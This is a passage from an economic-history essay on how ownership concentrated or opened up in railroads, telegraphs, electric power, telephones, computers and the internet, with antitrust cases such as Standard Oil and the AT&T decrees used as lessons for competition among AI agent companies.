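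Waiting is risky too, because a later ruling can't easily give a shop back years of customer records or get its customers to visit directly again. Interim measures like those on WhatsApp are a reasonable compromise where rivals could disappear before a case ends, since they keep the market open without committing the authority to a permanent rule.

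## Railroads, telegraphs and electric power: how ownership concentrated

Railroads, telegraph lines and power stations all began with many owners. In each industry, a few companies or financiers later took over most of the business, and the US government was slow to respond. In the late nineteenth century, a refiner that needed a freight train or a newspaper that needed a telegraph wire was in much the same position as a box maker that can reach its buyers only through one company's AI agent.

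### Railroads: from rival lines to seven groups

Private companies built most of the American railroad network. The federal government gave them land until 1871 but exercised little oversight, according to the Theodore Roosevelt Center's *The Interstate Commerce Act*. Several lines competed for freight between large cities such as New York and Chicago, but a farmer near a small station usually had only one. Railroads could therefore charge more for a short trip from that station than for a much longer one between cities.

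Where lines competed, few could stay profitable for long. Track is expensive to lay, but one more carload costs little to carry, so rivals could cut prices until nobody earned enough to pay for the track. Many had also borrowed heavily to build it. Railroad construction went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896, and in the early 1870s spending peaked at $400 million a year, nearly 5% of GDP, according to Fortune (2026). Companies tried to keep prices up by forming pools, or agreements to share traffic or revenue, but each member could gain by cheating.

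Financial crashes did more than pools to concentrate ownership. When a railroad couldn't pay its debts, a court appointed a receiver to run it while the creditors worked out who would own it. Figures from December 1893 in the business weekly Bradstreet's indicate that receivers held 24% of the country's rail mileage. The trains mostly kept running, but under new owners. Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* describes how J.P. Morgan's syndicate reorganised bankrupt lines into the Southern Railway, while Edward Harriman and James J. Hill built up systems in the West and North. By the early 1900s, seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the mileage.

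Seven equal groups that together held two-thirds of a national market would add only about 635 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, far below the 1,800 above which US regulators consider a market highly concentrated. But a farmer with only one station nearby couldn't use a railroad a thousand miles away, so the national figure is a poor measure of the power that farmer faced.

### What the railroads' power did

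The best-known beneficiary was a railroad customer, Standard Oil. From 1868, railroads paid it rebates on the oil it shipped east, and in some later years they also paid it "drawbacks" on oil its competitors shipped, according to Crane, in *Were Standard Oil's Rebates and Drawbacks Cost Justified?* If the official rate were $1 a barrel, with a 30-cent rebate and a 20-cent drawback, Standard would pay 70 cents to ship a barrel, while a rival would pay the full dollar and the railroad would give 20 cents of it to Standard. Montague, an early historian of the company, put its share of the US oil business at 95% by 1878.

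Granitz and Klein (1996), in *Monopolization by "Raising Rivals' Costs"*, argue that the railroads agreed to this because they had formed a cartel in oil transport, where entry was difficult, and needed someone to enforce it. Standard did so by moving its shipments from one railroad to another until each had its agreed share. In return, the railroads helped Standard acquire refineries. On this account, the railroads controlled oil transport but had to share their power with a customer large enough to enforce the cartel.

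The Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil* disputes some of the traditional story. It finds little evidence that Standard bankrupted rivals by selling below cost. It also challenges the usual account of the South Improvement Company, a rebate scheme that it attributes to the president of the Pennsylvania Railroad. There can be an innocent reason for rebates, since large, regular shipments are cheaper to haul, but that can't easily explain a payment to Standard for oil it didn't ship.

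The railroads also had political influence. In November 2025, a guest told the journalist Derek Thompson that they created modern political lobbying and routinely traded favours with "friends" in politics. Shippers can still have reason to fear a railroad. *Union Pacific Tried to Conceal 'Offhand' Remarks Threatening Shippers* (Baratta, 2026) reports that, in a video regulators refused to keep secret, the company's chief executive spoke of charging shippers who had opposed its merger an extra 3 or 4 percent "to teach you a lesson". An offhand remark isn't a price rise, but such a threat matters only to customers who can't easily use another line.

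### A law that took almost twenty years to work

In 1887 Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act, which made railroads the first industry under federal regulation, according to the National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)*. The act created a commission to oversee railroads, required "just and reasonable" rates and banned special rates for favoured shippers. Farm groups, merchants and some railroad managers had campaigned for a law, as the University of Groningen's *The Interstate Commerce Act* recounts. The managers may have hoped a ban on rebates would end price wars they couldn't end themselves.

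In *Railroads: Rates and Regulation* (1912), Ripley titled the chapter on 1887 to 1905 "Emasculation of the Law". The courts did much to weaken the law. In 1897 the Supreme Court held that the Interstate Commerce Commission could reject a rate as unreasonable but couldn't set a new one, so a railroad could replace a rejected rate with one only slightly lower. Congress strengthened the ban on rebates in 1903. In 1906 it let the commission set maximum rates. It also restricted a form of self-preferencing that year by barring railroads from hauling most goods they produced themselves, such as coal from their own mines.

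The Supreme Court upheld the order to break up Standard Oil in 1911, 33 years after the company had reached 95% of the market. That was much too late to count as "in time" for the refiners that had competed with it.

Most of the railroads' customers did better than the refiners. Kshirsagar cites work by the economists Richard Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg showing that railroads raised productivity across the economy, and argues that the gains lasted whichever group owned the local line. A farmer in Iowa who could sell grain in Chicago had reason to specialise and buy machinery. The railroad charged by weight and distance, couldn't tell which farms were most profitable, and knew little about running one, so it captured only part of the gains it made possible. Kshirsagar notes, however, that regulation was also necessary and took nearly two decades to become effective.

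### Would an AI crash repeat the pattern?

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argues in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that an AI bust similar to the railroad crashes could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

The history of the railroads supports his main point, since ownership did become more concentrated after the crashes. The largest technology companies may also do well in an AI crash. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* points out that they can afford short-term losses while they wait for profitable uses. Kshirsagar adds that AI chips are useful for only one to three years. A newcomer could do little with a bankrupt data centre full of old chips, while Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta have enough cash to keep replacing theirs. His estimate may be too low, because cloud companies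 have generally spread the cost of servers over five or six years in their accounts.

However, the buyers after a crash don't have to be the strongest firms in the industry. Bankers reorganised many of the failed railroads. In the 1880s, John Mackay, who had made a fortune in silver mining, bought failed telegraph companies and joined them into a network that competed with the dominant firm. *What will an AI crash look like?* (Nandlall, 2026) suggests that utilities and infrastructure funds could acquire assets cheaply after a crash. Buildings and power connections outlast chips, and an owner without its own AI model would have good reason to rent them to any developer that could pay.

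Railroads collapsed largely because they couldn't pay their debts. According to Fortune, investors until recently were reassured that large technology companies were paying for much of the AI boom out of profits. Funding from profits makes a railroad-style wave of bankruptcies less likely, but if one came, those same companies would have the most money to buy weaker rivals. An open-weight model is harder to buy up than a railroad, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running them after the developer fails.

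Early regulation may not prevent consolidation. The Interstate Commerce Commission was already six years old when receivers took over a quarter of the rail network in 1893, and it didn't stop the consolidation that followed. Antitrust law was the first serious obstacle. In 1904 the Supreme Court ordered the breakup of Northern Securities, a company through which Hill, Morgan and their allies had combined competing railroads in the Northwest. A regulator that can supervise prices but can't block mergers would probably fail to stop consolidation in an AI crash as well.

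*After the AI Crash* (2026) goes further, proposing that Congress turn stranded data centres into a public cloud, regulate digital utilities much as it regulates other utilities, and pass a "Glass-Steagall for AI", named after the 1933 law that separated ordinary banks from investment banks. A public cloud would keep dominant firms from controlling the computers, but the government would have to pay for new chips every few years.

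Wheeler's prediction is most plausible for independent AI developers that depend on borrowed money and rented computers, and less plausible for data centres, which have more potential buyers.

### The telegraph: one company for a whole country

Samuel Morse tried and failed to sell his telegraph patent to the US government. His partners then failed to interest investors in a unified national system and sold the rights region by region, according to Nonnenmacher's *History of the U.S. Telegraph Industry*. Other inventors had rival designs, so many companies entered the business. In 1851 the census counted 75 of them, with 21,147 miles of wire. Four competed between New York and Buffalo alone, and prices on that route fell by more than half.

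The service was poor, though. A message from Boston to St. Louis might cross the lines of five companies, and if it arrived garbled or not at all, none of them took responsibility. A single company with lines along the whole route had a reason to be careful. It could also put all the wires between two cities on one set of poles. Mergers therefore improved service and reduced costs, but they also removed competitors.

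Patents and agreements between companies sped up the consolidation of the telegraph industry. In 1852 the Supreme Court ruled that a rival design infringed Morse's patent, and the companies using that design merged with those using Morse's. Later that decade, the six largest regional firms signed a pooling agreement called the Treaty of Six Nations. In 1866 Western Union absorbed its last two large competitors. According to Lindley's *Norvin Green and the Telegraph Consolidation Movement*, the result was the nation's first large monopoly.

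Western Union had more than 90% of the market, which implies a concentration index of at least 8,100. Yet by Nonnenmacher's figures, its traffic grew from 5.8 million messages in 1867 to 63.2 million in 1900, while the average price fell from $1.09 to 30 cents. Those figures imply that revenue tripled, from about $6 million to $19 million, and 30 to 40% of revenue was net profit. Customers gained from the telegraph, but profits that high over such a long period suggest that they would have gained more if Western Union had faced stronger competition.

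Western Union also gained influence through its tie to the Associated Press, a news service that newspapers ran together. It carried the service's reports on favourable terms, and the Associated Press gave Western Union its business and agreed not to support competing telegraph companies. This arrangement made it harder for newspapers outside the association to get national news quickly at a comparable price, and for new telegraph companies to win the news traffic they needed to pay for their wires. Editors who depended on both Western Union and the Associated Press had a reason to be careful about criticising either.

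Congress reacted quickly to the merger but achieved little. The Telegraph Act of 1866 let companies build lines along postal roads, and in return gave the government an option to buy their lines after five years, which it never used to buy out Western Union. Wolff, in *The Telegraph Act of 1866*, regards the debate in Congress as a bold response to a monopoly on an unprecedented scale, though the law had limited aims. Members of Congress introduced bills in almost every session to regulate the industry or have the government enter it, but Nonnenmacher reports that Western Union's lobby blocked nearly all of them.

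Rivals didn't restore much competition either. The financier Jay Gould assembled a competing network in 1874, mainly to win control of Western Union. He succeeded in 1881 and merged the two companies. Mackay's company, Postal Telegraph, lasted much longer and at times had 10% to 20% of the market, but it never threatened Western Union's lead. The telephone, whose patent Western Union had declined to buy for $100,000, was the serious threat, but it didn't fully displace the telegraph until the twentieth century.

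Britain chose state ownership of the telegraph. Parliament authorised the Post Office to buy the private companies, and the Post Office took over the inland service in 1870. It charged a shilling for 20 words regardless of distance and offered low rates to newspapers in general, so no private company could decide which papers got the news cheaply. But the purchase cost far more than the government had first estimated, and the service generally lost money.

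Under state ownership, British newspapers got fairer access to the telegraph than American ones, but the telegraph remained a monopoly that the Post Office had its own reasons to protect. After a court ruled in 1880 that a telephone was legally a kind of telegraph, the Post Office made private telephone companies buy licences and pay it a tenth of their receipts.

### Electric power: motors spread while generation concentrated

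A nineteenth-century factory usually had one steam engine that turned a long overhead shaft, with belts running down to each machine. A small workshop couldn't justify an engine of its own and often had to rent a room in a building that had one. With an electric motor, the workshop could drive a single machine and pay only for the current it used.

Factories took decades to switch to electric power. The economic historian Paul David wrote in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories around 1900, nearly 20 years after the first central power stations opened. They passed half only around 1920. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the shafts and belts. Larger gains came once they gave each machine its own motor and arranged the factory around the work instead of the shaft. Kshirsagar,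 drawing on David, notes that this made flexible layouts, and eventually the assembly line, possible.

Many early users of electricity, including factories and hotels, had their own generators, and small companies or town governments served the rest of the market. But large generators were more efficient, and one station could serve customers who needed power at different times. If a workshop uses 100 kilowatts by day and a theatre uses 100 kilowatts at night, they need 200 kilowatts of generators if each has its own, but only 100 if they share a station. Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's main electric company, looked for customers who needed power at different times and bought many of the neighbouring utilities.

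Thousands of workshops came to own the motors that drove their machines just as ownership of the electricity supply was concentrating. A carpenter no longer depended on a landlord with a steam engine, but did depend on the only company with a wire to the shop. The utility sold power by the kilowatt-hour and knew little about what the carpenter made with it, which limited how much of the benefit it could take. A count of electricity users would have shown power spreading to small firms but missed the growing concentration in who owned the power stations.

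### How a pyramid controls a great deal with little money

Insull and other utility owners used holding companies, whose main business is to own shares in other companies. An owner who stacked one holding company on another could control a huge utility by investing very little money.

Suppose a utility has $100 million of power stations and wires. It raised half the money from bonds, a quarter from preferred shares, which pay a fixed dividend but carry no votes, and a quarter from common shares, which carry all the votes. An investor can control the utility by buying just over half the common shares, for about $12.5 million. If a holding company buys those shares instead and raises the money in the same proportions, an investor can control the holding company for one-eighth as much, about $1.6 million. Each further layer divides the cost by eight again.

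| What the investor buys | Cost of control | Plant controlled per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Half the utility's common shares | $12.5 million | $8 |
| Half the common shares of one holding company above it | $1.56 million | $64 |
| Half the common shares of a second holding company above the first | $195,000 | $512 |

As a formula:

cost of control = A × (v / 2)ⁿ

where A is the value of the utility's assets, v is the share of each company's capital that carries votes, and n is the number of companies in the chain, including the utility.

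A pyramid makes profits at the top very large and very fragile. If the utility earns $6 million a year, bonds pay 5% and preferred shares pay 6%, then $2 million is left for the utility's common shares. Half of that goes to the first holding company, which pays $500,000 to its own bondholders and preferred shareholders. Half of what remains, $250,000, goes to the second holding company. After its own payments of $62,500, the second company has $187,500 left for its common shareholders, a return of 48% on their money.

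If the utility's earnings fall by a sixth, to $5 million, the first holding company receives $500,000, exactly what it owes its own bondholders and preferred shareholders. The second receives nothing and can't pay the interest on its bonds. The company that controls the power stations is then bankrupt, even though they still run at a profit.

Real pyramids were messier and often had more layers. By 1932, eight holding companies controlled about three-quarters of the privately owned US electricity industry. State commissions regulated what local utilities charged, but they had little authority over a holding company in another state. The holding company could charge its own utilities high fees for engineering and management, and the utilities could try to recover the cost from customers. Insull's companies collapsed in 1932, and investors lost more than $2 billion, or nearly $50 billion today,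 according to Kshirsagar.

### Breaking up the pyramids and building public power

The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 required large holding companies to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal financial regulator, and generally let them keep only utilities that formed one connected system in a region. It also limited them to two layers of holding companies above an operating utility. In the example, two layers would still allow an investor with $195,000 to control $100 million of plant, so this rule stopped only the tallest pyramids. The regional limit did more to disperse ownership. Companies challenged the act in court, but the Supreme Court upheld its breakup provisions in 1946, and reorganisations continued into the 1950s. Afterwards, most customers still had a single regional supplier, but far fewer of those suppliers had the same owner.

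Some customers could buy electricity from public or cooperative systems instead of private companies. By the early 1920s, roughly 3,000 American towns had their own electric systems. Most were small and produced little of the country's power, but a town that could build a plant had a credible alternative to a private company that charged too much. In 1933 the federal government set up the Tennessee Valley Authority to build dams and sell their electricity, largely through local public utilities and cooperatives. Supporters of public power wanted to use the authority's rates as a yardstick for private ones. Private companies called the comparison unfair because the authority had cheaper financing and tax advantages.

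Rural cooperatives brought electricity to people whom private power companies had mostly not served. In the mid-1930s, only about one US farm in ten had electricity from a power line, because long lines to a few scattered houses earned little. From 1935, a new federal agency, the Rural Electrification Administration, lent money to cooperatives that farmers formed to build and own local lines. By the early 1950s, about nine farms in ten had electricity. Most cooperatives bought their power from outside suppliers, so their members still had to bargain over its price.

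## Telephones, transistors, computers and the internet: how ownership was opened

Two patents gave the Bell telephone company a near-monopoly until the first expired in March 1893 and the second in January 1894. Small telephone companies began serving towns that had no telephones as soon as the law let them, about forty years before farmers formed electric cooperatives.

### Telephones: rivals that couldn't connect

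Bell's managers had mainly wanted to link businesses in large cities. In 1884, Bell had exchanges in only 52 of more than 7,000 incorporated towns with fewer than 10,000 people (Mueller, *Universal Service*, 1997). A small local exchange was cheap to build, and about 6,000 independent companies opened after the patents expired (Broadband Breakfast, *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*). The number of telephones in the country grew from 266,000 at the start of 1894 to 6.1 million at the start of 1908. Over roughly the same period, Bell's revenue per telephone fell by about half after inflation, probably mainly because of lower prices (Purple Motes, *early U.S. telephone competition*).

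| Year | Bell's share of US telephones | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1894 | 89% | Purple Motes |
| 1908 | 50% | Purple Motes |
| 1921 | 64% | Broadband Breakfast |
| 1939 | 83% | Broadband Breakfast |

Even with competition, customers of different telephone companies couldn't always call each other. In late 1894 the manager of an independent exchange in Mt. Sterling, Kentucky, asked to connect to Bell's lines so that his subscribers could call Lexington, about thirty miles away. He offered to build the connecting line himself. Bell refused such requests everywhere, because a connected rival could use its network without accepting its control. Common carriage law protected customers but gave rivals no right to connect. In 1886 the Supreme Court had distinguished a railroad's duty to serve the public from its dealings with other carriers, and later courts applied the same reasoning to telegraphs.

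Mueller argues that Bell's refusal increased competition for a time, because an independent that couldn't use Bell's lines had to build its own. This was inconvenient for customers. In Portland, Oregon, about 7,000 subscribers paid for both services in 1913. The Hotel Oregon had telephones from Bell's rival in all 400 rooms, but guests had to walk to the lobby or a hallway to call a Bell number.

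Theodore Vail, who became president of Bell's parent company, AT&T, in 1907, wanted a single system for the whole country and bought many of the independents. By 1913 AT&T faced antitrust action and calls for government ownership. It headed off both with the Kingsbury Commitment, a letter in which it promised to sell its shares in Western Union, stop buying competing telephone companies and open its long-distance lines to independents.

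The offer to connect was worth very little. It covered only exchanges more than fifty miles apart, but 95% of calls went shorter distances. Each call cost ten cents on top of the normal charge, and Bell's customers couldn't use the connection to call an independent's customers. Mueller found no evidence that any sizable independent took up the offer.

The ban on purchases had more effect, but it didn't last. The Justice Department soon allowed exceptions, including deals in which Bell and an independent swapped territories to give each a monopoly in its own. Congress lifted the ban in 1921. Over the next thirteen years, federal regulators approved 271 of AT&T's 274 requests to buy other companies, according to Broadband Breakfast. By 1939 AT&T had 98% of the long-distance wire.

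Weak enforcement is only part of the explanation. Mueller points out that several large independents were still in business after 1913 and that governments had the legal tools to protect them. Voters and city councils often supported mergers because they wanted one telephone that could reach everybody. They might have got this without a monopoly if competing companies had had to connect their networks on fair terms. Several states tried to require this, but courts disagreed about whether they could. California's highest court called one such order "confiscatory" in 1913, while Wisconsin's upheld a similar order in 1916.

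New technology explains little of either the opening or the closing of the telephone market. The equipment for small exchanges existed before 1894, and Bell regained its monopoly without a new invention. The law deserves little credit for the opening either. An article in Mises Wire, from an institute that favours free markets, argues that the state had created the monopoly by granting the patents.

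### The 1956 decree: free patents and a closed market

By the 1950s AT&T owned or controlled 98% of US long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of local ones. Its manufacturing company, Western Electric, made more than 90% of telephone equipment, and its research arm, Bell Labs, was probably the most inventive industrial laboratory in the world. In 1949 the government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T. The Department of Defense, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied against a break-up.

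The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a court-enforced settlement. The decree did not break up AT&T, but it required the company to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge and stay out of every business except telecommunications. Because the decree changed access to the patents without changing who owned the telephone network, economists can study the effect of patent access alone.

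Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured later invention by counting how often other companies' patents cited Bell's. They compared 4,533 Bell patents from before 1949 with about 70,000 patents from other owners, matched by year, technology class and number of earlier citations. Citations to the two groups followed the same trend until 1954, when AT&T offered to settle by licensing all its patents for reasonable royalties. From 1955 to 1960, other companies cited the average Bell patent 17% more often than expected from the comparison patents.

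Young, small companies and individual inventors gained the most, citing Bell's patents 32% more, compared with about 6% more for everyone else. Small firms had little to offer Bell in an exchange of patents, so they had probably found licences hard to get. Watzinger and colleagues value the extra inventions at up to $5.7 billion in today's money, but that assumes nobody would have made any of them without the decree.

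Electronics was growing quickly anyway, so a technological boom could have raised the citations without the decree. But a boom should also have led General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse to cite Bell's patents more. The decree didn't give them free licences, because they already had agreements to share patents with Bell. Watzinger and colleagues found no increase in citations among these three companies and a fourth with a similar arrangement.

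Citations from telecommunications, the industry the government had sued to open, also barely increased. A manufacturer could now use Bell's patents to make a telephone, but AT&T's local companies bought from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones. As one witness told Congress, there was "no market in which you can sell the product". The industry still had new ideas, since Bell itself kept filing telecommunications patents. In the published version of the study, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) likewise described a lasting increase in innovation that occurred only outside telecommunications.

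The decree's other provision may also have contributed to the success elsewhere. A start-up that used a Bell patent in a measuring instrument knew that Bell could never enter that business. If Bell had been allowed to compete, its free patents might have attracted fewer newcomers.

### What the transistor licences added

Bell had already opened its most important invention to other companies by choice. The transistor, which switches and amplifies electric current, came out of Bell Labs in 1947. In 1952 Bell offered any company a licence to all its transistor patents for a $25,000 advance on royalties. It also held a nine-day course for more than 100 people from almost 40 companies. Sony took a licence in 1953 and made a pocket radio that sold more than 1.5 million units.

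Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021), in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, used the same kind of comparison and found that citations to the transistor patents rose by about 135%. Citations from other technology fields more than doubled, whereas the 1956 decree hardly changed citations from other fields to Bell's ordinary patents. The transistor patents gained few further citations when the decree cut the royalty to zero, so a standard offer and some teaching seem to have mattered more than the price. Companies that attended the course responded especially strongly, although most of the additional citations came from companies that hadn't attended.

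These results are less certain than those for the 1956 decree. The comparison includes only 72 transistor patents, and nothing else patented in those years was as important. Nagler and colleagues also can't tell whether licensing led to more inventions or just made them happen sooner. An invention this useful would surely have spread somehow, but the government's lawsuit was pending when Bell made its offer, and historians think its managers wanted to avoid looking like monopolists by charging high fees. Bell's engineers also hoped to learn from other companies' improvements. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, later said the lawsuit had allowed the independent chip industry "to really get started".

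### The 1984 break-up

Regulators spent decades ordering AT&T to change its behavior. By the early 1970s, MCI was carrying long-distance calls over microwave towers instead of wires, but its customers' calls still had to begin and end on local lines, most of which belonged to AT&T. The government sued AT&T again in 1974, and the company settled in January 1982. On January 1, 1984, it gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent regional firms known as the "Baby Bells". These firms had to give every long-distance company equal access to their local lines and couldn't manufacture equipment.

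The Baby Bells had no factory of their own to favour, so they began to buy more equipment from other manufacturers. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) cites research showing that Western Electric's share of the Bell companies' equipment purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986. The number of companies making telephone equipment grew from 259 to 403 between 1982 and 1987.

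To estimate the effect on invention, Watzinger and Schnitzer compared technologies in which Bell had been active before the lawsuit with closely related ones in which it hadn't. Patents by US inventors in Bell's fields rose by 19% relative to the others (95% confidence interval: 7% to 31%), or about 1,065 additional patents a year.

Many people had feared that the break-up would hurt Bell Labs. The Bell companies did file about 24% fewer patents afterward, relative to a weighted mix of IBM, Kodak and General Electric. But they filed more of the patents that later inventors cited most, and other companies' gains were far larger than Bell's losses.

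The early 1980s also brought software patents, looser rules for data services and rapid progress in digital electronics. Any of these might have increased patenting even without the break-up. When Watzinger and Schnitzer left out all software and data patents, the increase was still 16%. They also found that oil-related patents rose by about 15% after the break-up of Standard Oil in 1911, though a single case from such a different industry offers only limited support.

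The 1956 and 1984 results are more convincing together than separately. The free patents of 1956 didn't help equipment makers while AT&T controlled their customers, and invention rose after the 1984 breakup ended that control. New microwave technology made it affordable for MCI to enter the market, but MCI couldn't sell much without access to local lines. The study of the breakup can't separate the effect of splitting the company from the effect of the equal-access rule that came with it.

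The break-up left the bottleneck in local service in place, because each Baby Bell still had a near-monopoly in its region. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Section 271 Five Years After the Telecommunications Act* explains that the settlement kept them out of long distance so that they would have no reason to give other companies worse connections. From 1996, Congress let them back into long distance if they opened their local networks. Mergers followed, and by the end of 2006 one company owned four of the original seven as well as AT&T, whose name it had taken. But by then, mobile phones and cable companies gave many households another way to make a call.

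### Computers: from IBM to Microsoft

In the 1960s IBM dominated the market for large computers and included software in the price of the machine, so independent programmers had to persuade customers to pay for something IBM appeared to give away. In June 1969, five months after the government filed an antitrust suit against it, IBM announced that it would charge separately for much of its software. Independent companies could now compete on price, and packaged software grew into a separate industry.

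The lawsuit may have sped up IBM's decision, but the company also had business reasons for it. Software was becoming expensive to write, and many customers were paying for programs they didn't use. IBM's technology also helped its new competitors. Since 1964 the company had sold a family of computers that could all run the same programs, so an independent company could write a program once and sell it to thousands of customers. No court ever ruled on whether IBM had to separate its prices. The government dropped the case in January 1982, on the day AT&T's settlement became public.

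By then IBM had opened another layer without a court order. To get a personal computer on sale quickly in 1981, it bought the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft, and it published the machine's technical details. Microsoft kept the right to sell its system to others. Compaq and many more companies soon built computers that ran the same programs, and IBM lost control of the design. In 1987 it tried to regain control with a new design that rivals had to license, but most kept building on the old one.

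Competition among computer makers made the operating system more valuable to its owner. Suppose a buyer will pay $2,000 for a working computer, and the machine costs $1,200 to make. If only one company makes the machine and many offer interchangeable operating systems, the maker can keep almost all of the $800 difference. If many companies make identical machines, competition pushes their price down to $1,200, and a single operating-system company can charge up to $800. In this example, opening the hardware to competition changes who gets the $800 but saves the buyer nothing. Real buyers did benefit, because computer makers kept cutting their costs.

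Microsoft's position was hard to attack because people choose an operating system for the programs it runs, and programmers write for the system most people use. The government called this the "applications barrier to entry". *United States v. Microsoft*, a critique of the antitrust case against the company, puts the number of Windows programs at more than 70,000. Netscape's web browser threatened to weaken this barrier because programs that ran in a browser could work on any computer.

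Microsoft gave away its browser, built it into Windows and restricted how computer makers could promote Netscape's. The US government and a group of states sued Microsoft in May 1998. In June 2000 a judge ordered the company to split into an operating-system company and an applications company. A year later an appeals court agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly but threw out the break-up order. The settlement of November 2001 stopped Microsoft from punishing computer makers that promoted rival software and required it to share technical information with other developers.

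Under the proposed split of Microsoft, one company would still have owned all of Windows, whereas AT&T had lost the local lines that its rivals depended on. The government hoped that the new applications company would develop a competing operating system. *United States v. Microsoft* argues that the company was unlikely to have managed this alone, and that a break-up would probably have led to higher prices and incompatible products.

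The case came too late for Netscape, which AOL bought in 1999 and which had lost most of its users by 2001. Windows still dominated personal computers, but the growth of websites and smartphones that didn't need it eventually made it less important. That supports the view that technology did more than the law. However, Google reached most of its early users through Microsoft's browser, and Microsoft could have made that difficult. Some observers believe the antitrust case discouraged it from trying. Nobody can test this directly, but Microsoft would have taken a considerable risk by obstructing Google while under court supervision.

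### The internet: an open base with owners on top

The US Department of Defense paid for the network that became the internet, and the National Science Foundation later funded a national backbone for universities. From 1983 the defence network used TCP/IP, a set of published rules that let any network exchange data with any other. In 1993 CERN, the European physics laboratory, put the basic software of the World Wide Web in the public domain. When the US government handed the backbone to private companies in 1995, it was already the case that no single company could charge for using TCP/IP or decide who could publish a website.

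Earlier changes in telephone regulation helped people get online. AT&T had tried to ban a plastic cup that fitted over a telephone mouthpiece, but in 1956 a court sided with the cup's maker. In 1968 regulators went further and let customers attach other companies' electronic devices to the network. Households could later plug in a modem from any manufacturer and dial any internet provider.

Cheaper computers and faster modems might have put people online anyway. Private services such as CompuServe and AOL already had millions of customers in the mid-1990s, but each decided what its members could easily reach. Public ownership alone didn't guarantee openness either. In France, the state telephone company's Minitel network served millions of homes from the 1980s, but the company billed users for other firms' services and kept a share of the revenue. Technology made a mass network likely, but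 the public, royalty-free rules had more to do with why nobody owned it.

Those rules covered how to move data and display pages. They left companies to solve other problems, and the solutions became places where power could concentrate:

- **Search.** Once anyone could publish a website, people needed help finding the right one. Google came to handle about 90% of US searches, and in 2021 it paid more than $26 billion to be the default search engine on phones and in browsers. A federal judge ruled in August 2024 that it had illegally maintained a monopoly.
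- **App stores.** Smartphones used the open internet but moved much of people's activity into apps. For most of the iPhone's history, Apple's store was the only ordinary way to install one, and Apple took up to 30% of many sales.
- **Cloud.** Anyone may run a server, but from 2006 Amazon made it easier to rent one. Three companies now have most of the market.

Users could avoid some of these companies more easily than an equipment maker could avoid AT&T. A reader can still go to a newspaper's website without using Google, and a business can buy its own servers. But an app developer who wanted to reach iPhone owners had much less choice.

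In September 2025 the judge in the Google case restricted the company's exclusive deals and ordered it to share some data with rivals, but he refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. An important reason was that AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. If people ask an agent instead of searching, Google may lose some of its hold on search while the agent's owner gains the power to choose what they see. Protocols such as MCP could let every agent reach every shop, as TCP/IP let every computer reach every website, but they would not affect which shop an agent recommends.

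## Which conditions changed the outcome, and whether agents share them

Western Union and AT&T dominated their industries for decades, yet thousands of small telephone companies opened after 1894, and nobody has ever owned the internet's basic protocols. Six conditions might explain these differences, and each should, in theory, help keep ownership dispersed.

| Condition | Cases that fit | Cases that don't | AI agents in December 2026 |
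|---|---|---|---|
| Others can use the key knowledge | Telephones after 1894; the transistor; Bell's other patents after 1956 | Telephone equipment after 1956 | Known: good open-weight models exist. Disputed: whether companies will keep publishing them |
| Small units are efficient | Local telephone exchanges; electric motors | Bell regained its monopoly although exchanges were still cheap to build | Known: yes for using agents. Disputed: training the best models |
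| Rivals can connect to the network | Long-distance calls after 1984; the internet | Telegraph companies passed on each other's messages but still merged | Known: shared protocols exist. Disputed: access to phones and shops |
| Buyers can organise their own supply | Town power systems; rural electric cooperatives | Newspapers' own news service allied itself with Western Union | Known: technically possible. Disputed: whether enough buyers would do it |
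| Law acts before consolidation | Rules that let customers attach their own devices to telephone lines, made before home internet | The 1887 railroad law was early and weak; the 1935 and 1984 break-ups were late and effective | Known: the EU has acted early on Android phones. Disputed: whether its rules will work |
| No crash lets large firms absorb small ones | Railroads, where a crash did lead to consolidation | The telegraph consolidated without a crash on that scale; Insull's collapse helped bring about a break-up | Unknown: there has been no crash |

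No condition fits every case, but separating starting a business from staying in business makes the pattern clearer. Free knowledge and cheap small units brought in new firms, but these firms lasted only if they could reach customers without the dominant company's permission. Agent companies can start fairly easily, but they are much less certain to keep their access to customers.

### Knowledge and small units

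Telephones met the first two conditions in 1894, when the patents had expired and a town could build an exchange cheaply, so we can't tell from that case which condition mattered more. Electric power is better evidence about the effect of size, since small motors spread to workshops while generation moved to large, more efficient stations.

The 1956 decree, which made Bell's patents free to use, is the best evidence on the effect of sharing knowledge. The free patents encouraged invention in other industries but hardly at all in telephone equipment, where AT&T still controlled the customers. Free AI models could have a similarly uneven effect, helping a company that sells bookkeeping agents directly to accountants more than one whose customers must find it through Google's or OpenAI's agent.

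Small companies can already rent or download a capable model, but economists still disagree about whether training a leading one is a natural monopoly.

AI developers' secrets may also last longer than Bell's patents did. A patent makes an invention public and expires on a known date, but a developer can keep its training methods secret indefinitely. Rivals then have to work them out, hire people who know them or wait for another company to publish something similar.

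### Connection on usable terms

Poor connections gave the telegraph companies a reason to merge, because none of them was responsible for a message's whole journey. The same problem could arise with agents. If an order goes wrong somewhere between one company's agent, another's payment system and a third's shop, customers may prefer a single company that runs all three.

Even a formal right to connect can be useless, as AT&T's 1913 offer to independent telephone companies was in practice.

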